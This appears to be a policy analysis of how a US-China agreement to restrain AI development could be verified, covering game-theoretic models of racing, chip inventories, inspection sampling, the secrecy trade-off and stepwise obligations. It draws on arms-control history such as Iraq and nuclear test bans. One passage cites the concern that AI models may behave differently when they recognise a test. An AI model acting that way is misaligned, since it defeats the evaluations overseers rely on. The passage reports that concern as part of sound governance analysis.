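A leader may have a high p before signing anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest that joining could still make sense for a side with an 80% chance of winning the race, but at their example values that side expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It would join if W were below about 1.39 or d above about 17%.

The follower could also compensate the leader for joining. With a 20% chance of winning, the follower expects 0.27 from a race. If the two sides can transfer value, it could give up between 0.08 and 0.73 of its benefit and both would still do better than by racing. Aarne and Petrie mention concessions of this kind. A single transfer in advance would be risky, however, because the leader could accept it and then race anyway.

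Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who is tempted to defect. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, the follower often has more reason to race. The conclusions differ because of what each analysis assumes about a pause. Aarne and Petrie assume that compliance gives both sides the same payoff, so a leader that joins gives up its advantage. Roussel and colleagues assume that two pausing states still develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but do so with maximum care. The leader remains the likely winner and can keep its advantage at less risk, while the follower can overtake it only by taking less care.

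The deciding quantity in their model is the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

- If the cost is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both sides race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each side will pause only if it expects the other to pause.
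- Above about 8.9 times, each side will pause even if the other races.

The result changes when one side is well ahead. If the leader would win an equal contest 88% of the time, then at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever happens, and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

Which side needs closer watching therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves or cancels a lead. Daley's reference case lets both countries continue training under monitoring, so the leader would keep much of its advantage and the follower might be more tempted to cheat. An agreement to halt development would deny the leader the prize it expected to win, so the leader would probably be more tempted.

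The model treats the contest as a single choice and takes the harm from losing control as given. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see this harm as severe, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers the danger serious enough to give up a lead.

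In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In such a race, a few weeks of undetected work would raise p sharply, making it more attractive to cheat on a verification agreement, but d would also be higher, which discourages cheating.

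### Would a state race against a rival that had stopped?

Some people reject any restraint because they think the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Roussel and colleagues cite a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to plans by the head of China's Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

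Almost everyone in this debate accepts that it could be disastrous for one country to pause alone. They disagree about what a country would do if it were sure its rival had stopped, and therefore about whether two countries could stop together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would race anyway, because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma it would stop too.

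*The Manhattan Trap* argues for the trust dilemma by accepting its opponents' premise that superintelligence would overturn the military balance. In that case, a rival with nuclear weapons would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the work was complete or steal the model. A system able to defeat national armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Progress would probably have to be extremely fast for one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

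In Aarne and Petrie's terms, the threats of war and loss of control raise d, and the threat to domestic institutions lowers W. The argument therefore works well against anyone who assumes a very high W and a d of only a few per cent. It is weaker against a government that expects a large but gradual advantage, because much of the danger comes from the suddenness of the change. It also cannot establish that d rises fast enough to offset a very large W.

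The paper then claims that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival is complying. The expected value of restraint is 10 × q, and the expected value of racing is 2 × q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better when q exceeds 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival is complying.

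That low figure comes from the payoffs, which the paper chose to illustrate the game and did not estimate. Aarne and Petrie's values make restraint much more demanding. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning if both defect at once. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, the confidence a state needs depends on p as follows:

| First defector's chance of winning (p) | Confidence needed in the rival's compliance |
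|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 42% |
| 0.70 | 83% |
| 0.74 | almost 100% |

An agreement can thus pass Aarne and Petrie's test and still fail in practice. At p = 0.7, neither side would gain by cheating a partner it knew to be honest, but each would have to be 83% sure that its partner was honest, and few people would claim to be that sure about a rival's secret programmes. Faster detection reduces both the gain from cheating and the amount of trust that each side needs.

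Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports the same conclusion. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It therefore races, because that carries the lower risk. To change that decision, verification would have to bring the estimated chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. This is a much stricter requirement than 11% confidence, even though the paper is optimistic about cooperation.

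### Why a long future helps and hurts

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a single breach ends the agreement and starts the final race. Many agreements last for years, and each side complies partly to keep the future benefits of compliance. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. Fearon studied how it affects both the bargaining over an agreement and its enforcement.

In his enforcement stage, a state receives z in each period while both comply. If it cheats, it receives a larger amount, a, until the other side detects the breach and responds. After that, cooperation ends for good and the state loses c in every period. It also gives less weight to the future than to the present, at a rate r. The state complies if:

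r × detection lag ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the lag includes the time needed to respond. For example, if z is 0.5, a is 2 and c is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.51. If r is 10% a year, the agreement holds with a detection lag of up to five years. But if a government expects the contest over AI to be over in about a year, later benefits hardly count. Its r is then about 100% a year, and the longest tolerable lag is six months. A belief that the decisive moment is near can therefore undermine an agreement even if inspections are as good as before.

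Unequal terms have a similar effect. If one side's share in the same example falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its limit drops from 0.51 to 0.39, because it has less to lose by cheating.

A longer future also makes it harder to reach agreement. Fearon models bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out for its preferred version of the deal, and both are worse off without a deal until one gives way. If the deal will last for decades, better terms are worth more and waiting a little longer matters less. In his worked example, the states discount the future by 10% a year and reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate in the same formula doubles the average wait from one year to two and reduces the chance of agreement in the first year to 39%.

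This is the slowest outcome the model allows, and it depends on the assumption that only two versions of the deal are possible. Negotiators may settle sooner if they can agree on terms between the two, though Fearon found no clear answer in bargaining theory for that case.

For an AI agreement, a short initial term would reduce the incentive to hold out over terms such as the compute threshold. But it would also bring earlier renegotiation and a risk of hold-up, so the drafter has to accept some of one problem to reduce the other.

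Fearon's model also offers an explanation for negotiations that produce little. He predicts that when governments expect an agreement to be unenforceable, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, adopt vague commitments, or not bargain at all. The American and Chinese arrangements of 2026, with their dialogue, incident channel and unpublished guardrails, fit this prediction. They fit equally well with the view that Washington feels too far ahead to want limits, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

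### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

One-sided restraint is dangerous because it changes the gap between the rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different kind of bargain, meant to keep that gap steady, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a follower in exchange for the follower giving up its own attempt to develop the most powerful technology. The paper is a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

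Each side in the model can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery. Enough discoveries lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage, but nobody knows in advance how many are needed. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the follower stays the same distance behind. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, the bargain ends and the two sides race.

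The follower gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both benefit from fewer accidents. The follower stays close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

Cash would not always achieve this. If the leader paid the follower to stay out, the gap would grow until the follower was too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresees this would start racing before it reached that point, and a leader that foresees that would stop paying even earlier, so the arrangement can collapse before it starts. Stafford and Trager find some conditions in which sharing works and payment does not, and others in which only payment works.

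When the stakes are high and everyday AI advances are fairly valuable, sharing may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both sides cooperate when the follower is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader sees too little danger to share. Lower stakes do not necessarily help, since when they make losing a quarter as bad in this example, the leader no longer fears the race enough to share at any gap.

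Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. But they acknowledge research suggesting that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Shared AI discoveries could be at least as easy to divert. The bargain would also require the United States to share AI knowledge with China while restricting China's access to chips.

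The main model assumes that each side can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two ways. In the first, the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. Sharing can still work if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are frequent or costly, because the follower then gains little from secret research, and an accident would reveal it. In the second, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no new discoveries may eventually run out of them to share, and the follower cannot tell this from cheating.

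Each version removes monitoring for only one side, so neither shows that two rivals could do without any verification. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need at least a way to detect large-scale cheating.

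## Setting how fast cheating is found and how much inspection reveals

Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, but inspection also exposes the inspected side's secrets. A drafter has to set detection speed and disclosure together, and the available methods differ greatly in both.

### What inspectors can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into four parts: establishing that owners report their computing accurately, that the reported work follows the rules, that known data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. The paper points out that a cheat will choose whichever part is weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%. The study is a working paper from the American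 research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed.

Verification proposals usually start with chip inventories. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a cheat could spread one training run across many small sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also rely on chip tracking in their draft agreement to halt dangerous AI development. An inventory reveals how many chips a country has and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

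Inspectors need either hardware support or access to the data centre to learn what the chips are doing. Inside, they could install power meters, or network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and compare the readings with the owner's declaration. They could also repeat part of a declared job on a separate cluster that both sides trust. All these methods still need development, and the trusted cluster would be hard to build because each side would have to be sure that the other could not steal from it.

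An attestation is a digitally signed record that a chip produces about its own location or activity. A chip can confirm its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response times show roughly how far away it is. The owner could fake the result by extracting the secret key that signs the record. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can log the chip's activity. A related technology, Confidential Computing, can run an agreed test on a model and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one type of flexHEG in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

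Governments can use satellites, intercepted communications and spies without the other side's consent. They can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, which needs no new technology. Both methods have an uncertain chance of success. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

The timings in this table are inferences from how each method works, because no two states have operated such a regime.

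| Method | When it could expose a violation | Readiness | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | At the next count | Inspectors could start now | Number and location of chips |
| Data-centre visits and cameras | At the next visit, or sooner if a camera records chips leaving | Inspectors could start now | Layout, capacity and anything else in view |
| Power meters and network taps | During the run, if someone reviews the data continuously | Need development and testing | Patterns of use; taps could also expose code and models |
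| Chip attestations | During the run | Partly available, but not secure against a state | Possibly just a location or a pass/fail result |
| Outside intelligence | Unpredictable | Already in use | Nothing the rival could not collect anyway |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Unpredictable | Could start with little preparation | Potentially anything the person knows |

### Turning detection time into a lead

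A cheat who knows the inspection schedule will start just after a visit. The longest likely detection time is therefore:

gap between checks + time to analyse the results + time to settle doubts

The time spent resolving ambiguous evidence is easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to such evidence by first asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks. If visits take place every 30 days, analysis takes a week and the two governments argue for three weeks, detection can take 58 days.

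That would be soon enough to interrupt a four-month run, but not the 30-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example. A cheat with 20,000 chips could finish that run in 15 days. The drafter should therefore base the inspection interval on the number of chips a cheat could gather, not on how long developers' runs usually take.

One way to estimate the resulting lead is to look at the length of task that AI can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. If this length doubles every four months, the gain from an undetected period is:

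2^(undetected months / 4)

A doubling time of four months means growth by a factor of 1.4 in two months and 2.8 in six months. Measurements published in 2026 show a similar or faster rate. METR, an American AI testing organisation, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which means growth by a factor of about 1.6 in two months and 4.1 in six months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

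These factors are only a rough guide to the advantage a cheat would gain. The trend comes from an entire industry working openly, and a secret project would probably have fewer chips and people. The calculation also assumes that the rival makes no progress, as might happen under a halt. In Daley's reference case, both sides continue training, so a cheat gains only the difference between its secret progress and its rival's permitted progress. Nobody knows how much a factor of 1.4 or 2.8 would raise the chance of winning a race, and whether cheating is worthwhile depends on that increase.

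### What a random sample can catch

Inspectors can't take apart every chip. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie propose that they thoroughly test a random sample, perhaps one in 1,000, as the devices leave the factory. If a cheat has altered n devices and inspectors test a share s of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

With 1,000 altered devices and a sample of one in 1,000, the chance of catching the batch is 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure and describe it correctly, but their footnote wrongly labels the formula as the probability that the sample contains no altered devices, which is 37%.

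The result depends heavily on how many devices the cheat needs:

| Altered devices | Chance that a sample of 1 in 1,000 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling works well for detecting a large secret training run, because such a run needs thousands of chips. It offers almost no protection against someone smuggling a finished model out of the system, since Aarne and Petrie say a single compromised device may be enough to do this.

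This calculation assumes that the test always recognises an altered device. If the test recognises one only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%. Repeated sampling makes detection more likely. If inspectors also drew a fresh sample every month from the chips in a data centre, and the test never failed, the chance of missing all 1,000 altered chips in three consecutive samples would be 5%.

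### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom add enough inspectors to deter all cheating. In their model, state A monitors state B, which could build up its arms. B is tempted to cheat because it might become stronger before A notices. More inspection reduces that temptation, but the more A sees, the better A would do in a war or an arms race against B.

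For B to comply, it must expect to lose at least as much as it gains by cheating. Leaving out a small adjustment for the passage of time, the condition is:

(s + m × (1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and A could offer B all of it as a reward for complying. G is B's gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

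Suppose s is 5%, V is 10, G is 100 and k is 1. B's expected gain from cheating is then 4, and the agreement holds if m is at least 37%. If successful arming were worth 160, m would have to be at least 68%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of m the transparency requirement.

Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. Beyond it, A would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the maximum in the example is reached at a detection chance of 50%, a deal is possible when B's temptation is 100 but not when it is 160. Without this maximum, the model implies that the two sides could reach a deal however large the temptation.

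If A can see enough without B's help, the parties can make a "closed" deal with no inspections. If A needs B's help and can get it without learning too much, they can make an "open" deal. Otherwise they make no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find all three outcomes in the historical record. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see the work. The powers could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, since a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft factories to military production. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker. Britain refused them, partly because they would have shown how low its own military stocks had fallen, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

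Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after both concluded that narrower inspections would reveal little of importance. Soviet leaders had come to think that their military resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This suggests that the trade-off between finding cheating quickly and protecting secrets depends partly on what officials believe about their own secrets, and that those beliefs can change.

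### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the clearest case of a country that others misjudged because it refused to be open. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, a United Nations body called UNSCOM had to check that the country gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

The United States had good reason to distrust Iraq. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. Outsiders discovered these only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq also kept the trained people it would need to start again.

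By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes and had no such weapons, although it planned to resume once sanctions ended. To prove it had stopped, Iraq would have had to open the places where it could most easily hide weapons work. These included Saddam's many large palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office organised his personal protection.

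Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

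American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, US intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing them. It had almost no direct evidence, but given Iraq's record of concealment, analysts did not expect to find much. After the United States invaded in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group had free access to the country and was able to establish that the programmes had ended.

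This account relies largely on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the common view that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. This is harder to establish because it assumes that the United States, which was trying to remove Saddam, would have left him in power if he disarmed. The inspections would also have had to be permanent, because Iraq planned to start again.

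The Iraq case is a reason not to treat every refusal of access under an AI agreement as proof of cheating. It also casts doubt on whether an international body can solve the problem by collecting the information and telling each government only whether the other complies. Both sides would have to trust that body to keep secrets, and American intelligence had penetrated the one in Iraq. Daley's joint secretariat would face the same risk from both its members.

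Expelling the inspectors would not have let Saddam take back what they had learned about his security. Disclosed secrets are in this sense a fully sunk investment, although some lose their value with time. Last year's schedule of training runs may soon be useless to a rival, while a better training method is useful until the rival discovers it independently. A drafter can therefore reduce the loss by delaying the release of some records, but this also slows the detection of cheating.

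### Where AI data centres fit

The trade-off between detecting cheating and revealing other information is worse for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use them (integration). Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more unrelated information when the technology is widely used.

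| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements faced few information problems | Warships: agreements relied on intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has serious verification problems. They also put AI in the dead zone. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe used their own judgment to classify each one.

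A data centre is a different object from AI in general, and it is moderately distinguishable. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. A large AI cluster is easy to recognise as a physical installation, but it is much harder to tell what the cluster is doing, since an operator can switch the same chips from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software. The relevant distinction in Daley's reference case is also between declared and undeclared training runs rather than between military and civilian ones.

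AI computing is highly integrated. Daley points out that one cluster may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector measuring a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing and which sites support national security work. But very large clusters are expensive and fairly few, so inspectors would not have to visit every place that uses AI. Daley places these clusters "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology, which seems more accurate than putting them in the dead zone.

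Some researchers doubt that any of this fits AI. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that governments make a category error when they apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose capability. It says the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This objection applies less to Daley's design, which counts one of those inputs, than to an agreement on what models can do. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that models are opaque, change rapidly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

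The parties may be able to make data centres easier to tell apart. Long-range missiles provide a precedent, though a disputed one. Negotiations to freeze their numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that the Soviet Union had begun to put military missiles in silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets.

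If Vaynman and Volpe are right, changing the equipment could help as much as improving the sensors. Scher and Thiergart describe one such change, in which operators arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions in text, but could not use them efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

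### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that the problems of secrecy and detection make each other worse. Suppose China supplies less data because it fears that its chip records reveal when its laboratories run experiments. The United States then becomes less certain that China is complying. American opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which adds to China's fear of spying.

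Daley draws the political part of this loop from the history of nuclear test bans. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismological findings. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of a full ban could also point to a real method of hiding a test, muffling the explosion in a large cavity, and assume it would work as well as possible. Opponents of a compute threshold could make the same assumption about every imaginable way to hide a training run.

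Better technology may not remove the tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. AI tools that find signs of an undeclared run in a set of records can also find signs of a laboratory's schedule or a shortage of chips. An inspected country must also consider what future tools could extract from data its rival has stored. More capable monitoring can therefore make an agreement less likely.

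This is possible but not a general rule. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better tools reduce the access needed to detect cheating, but they also reduce the access that is safe to grant. Agreement becomes harder only if the second effect is larger, and Daley measures neither. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that improvements in what a state can see from outside, such as by satellite, make agreements more likely, because the other side's secrets are exposed whether or not it signs. The difficulty arises with tools that need the other side's cooperation, unless that side can confirm exactly what they collect.

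Managed access, which sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see, is the oldest way to protect secrets during inspections. The 1987 missile treaty used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Managed access works when the evidence of compliance is separate from the secret. Inspectors can count chips without learning how a developer trains its models, but they cannot examine training code without seeing the developer's methods. Limits on access also leave places to hide violations, as American negotiators accepted in 1987.

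Minimal-disclosure proofs try to separate how fast cheating is found from how much inspection reveals. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties check a narrow set of claims and keep model weights and training data secret. Amodo builds tools of this kind, so it has an interest in their success. If the hardware is secure, the method should make it very hard to steal a model. If 1,000 groups of chips each produce one pass/fail result a day, the results total 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes, far too little to contain a frontier model.

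Inspection results that differ from day to day could reveal when a laboratory is busy, so the designer has to limit what the results show over time as well as what each one contains. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

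The third option is to keep military work in separate buildings that inspectors don't enter. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this approach, arguing that Iran would have rejected anything stricter and that imperfect monitoring may be enough.

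In an AI agreement, an exempt building could house the training run that the agreement forbids. The risk depends on how many chips the building holds and where the training threshold is set. At the speeds in the earlier example, 1,000 exempt chips would need 300 days to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations, so the exemption would permit about one secret run a year. The same chips would need 82 years to reach a threshold of 10^27. If the armed forces wanted 100,000 exempt chips, they could reach that higher threshold in 300 days.

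The limit would have to apply to all exempt sites together, since a government could link them. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm the number of chips going in, so the rival would learn how much computing power the armed forces have. That is still much less than it would learn by seeing what they use it for.

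## Ordering the steps and holding collateral

Even with good inspections, each side is exposed while it waits for the other to do its part. A drafter can shorten that wait by changing the order of the obligations and make it safer by having each side deposit something it would lose by cheating.

### Dividing the obligations

The drafter splits each obligation into pieces small enough that either side could tolerate losing one, and pairs each piece with a similarly burdensome step by the other side, due at the same time. Neither side begins the next pair until inspectors have confirmed the previous one. The earliest steps should be ones that a government could reverse or would want to take anyway.

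Applied to Daley's reference case, this might produce the following sequence, in which both countries take every step.

| Order | Matched step | What a country loses if the other stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require AI companies to keep tamper-evident records | Little, since the records help its own regulators |
| 2 | Test monitoring equipment together on a cluster that does no sensitive work | Staff time and some knowledge of its equipment |
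| 3 | Exchange chip inventories, a few sites at a time | The locations and numbers disclosed so far |
| 4 | Install meters in 10% of large data centres, then in further batches of 10% | Part of the equipment's cost, and patterns of use at those sites |
| 5 | Declare and monitor training runs above the threshold | Information about current work |

One party can usefully take some steps without waiting for the other to reciprocate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons whether or not it got anything in return, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

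Smaller steps also limit how far the balance between the rivals can shift. In the earlier example, A's restraint raised B's chance of winning a race from 0.6 to 0.8, and cheating became worthwhile above 0.74. If A splits the same restraint into four steps of 0.05 and B matches each one, B's chance never rises above 0.65. This assumes that each matching step by B fully cancels A's.

Steps can be hard to match when the two sides differ in size. If one country has 100 large data centres and the other has 40, and each opens four per round, the smaller country finishes after ten rounds, when the larger still has 60 to open. If each instead opens a tenth of its centres per round, they finish together, although the larger country discloses more each time. Some obligations can't be divided. A laboratory that reveals the central idea of a new training method has revealed nearly everything, so the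 drafter should leave such disclosures until last or replace them with pass/fail results.

### The problem of the last step

Suppose each step a side takes lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises the other side's by 15. If both take a step, each gains 5. If one side takes a step and the other then withholds its own, the first loses 10 and the second gains 15.

If both sides know there will be exactly ten rounds, neither has any future cooperation to lose in the tenth, so each does better by withholding whatever the other does, and both withhold. In the ninth round, both know the tenth will fail whatever they do, so they have no reason to perform in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the exchange never starts. Dividing the obligations reduces the most a side can lose at once from 100 to 10, but it doesn't give either side a reason to perform.

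One remedy is to leave the end open. Let x be the chance that another round follows the present one. A side that always performs can expect 5 / (1 − x) in total, while a side that cheats gets 15 once and nothing afterwards. Performing is at least as good if:

5 / (1 − x) ≥ 15

This holds when x is at least two thirds, which corresponds to an average of three rounds, including the current one. If inspectors need two rounds to discover cheating, the cheater collects 15 twice and x has to be at least 82%. Each check should therefore come before the next step.

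The alternative is for each side to post a deposit. In the last round, cheating brings in 10 more than performing, so a side does better by performing if it would forfeit a deposit of more than 10 for cheating. Once the last round is secure, the earlier ones are too, because a side that cheated would lose both the deposit and the remaining rounds. The same deposit can cover all ten rounds, whereas if the two sides exchanged everything at once, each would have to deposit more than 100.

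The deposit must be larger if inspections sometimes miss breaches. If they have a 50% chance of catching a breach, the deposit has to exceed 20. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of rounds, an honest side has a 40% chance of losing its deposit within ten rounds.

If the two sides take turns within each round, only the side that goes second needs to leave a deposit. The side that goes first gains nothing by holding back, since the other would then hold back as well.

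### Testing together before making binding promises

The second step in the table, joint testing, has a Cold War precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 it had still not entered into force, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. They favoured burying a cable near the bomb and calculating the explosion's size from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet side preferred seismometers, which work from a distance.

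In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on two nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. For the 28 days between the tests, only the United States had performed, and it risked little more than what the Soviet visitors could learn at one site. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that drew on both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December.

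The experiment settled a dispute over measurement between governments that had already agreed on the limit. Two AI rivals have not agreed on one, so a closer precedent may be the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976 with no test ban in sight. Its members designed a worldwide network of seismic stations and ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Joint testing can remove technical objections, but governments may still refuse for other reasons.

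Daley thinks two decades is too slow for AI. He proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises, to find out what each monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The testers would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose their funding and have others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust would handle the sensitive parts and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Starting early matters because governments have not yet committed to positions that the results might contradict.

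Bucknall and colleagues also consider verification research a promising area for rivals to work on together. They judge joint work by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or allow sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in shared equipment. Sabotage is a particular concern in verification because the two sides might later use the same equipment to check compliance with the agreement. Each side would therefore want to inspect the final devices itself, even if its own engineers had helped to design them.

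### The Russian uranium purchase

The United States and Russia kept a stepwise exchange going for two decades. In February 1993 they agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sell the resulting reactor fuel to the United States. By the official count, this was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. The plan was to dilute 10 tonnes a year for five years, then 30 tonnes a year for fifteen. The buyer, USEC, was an American state corporation until the government privatised it in 1998. It paid for the enrichment work in the fuel after each delivery.

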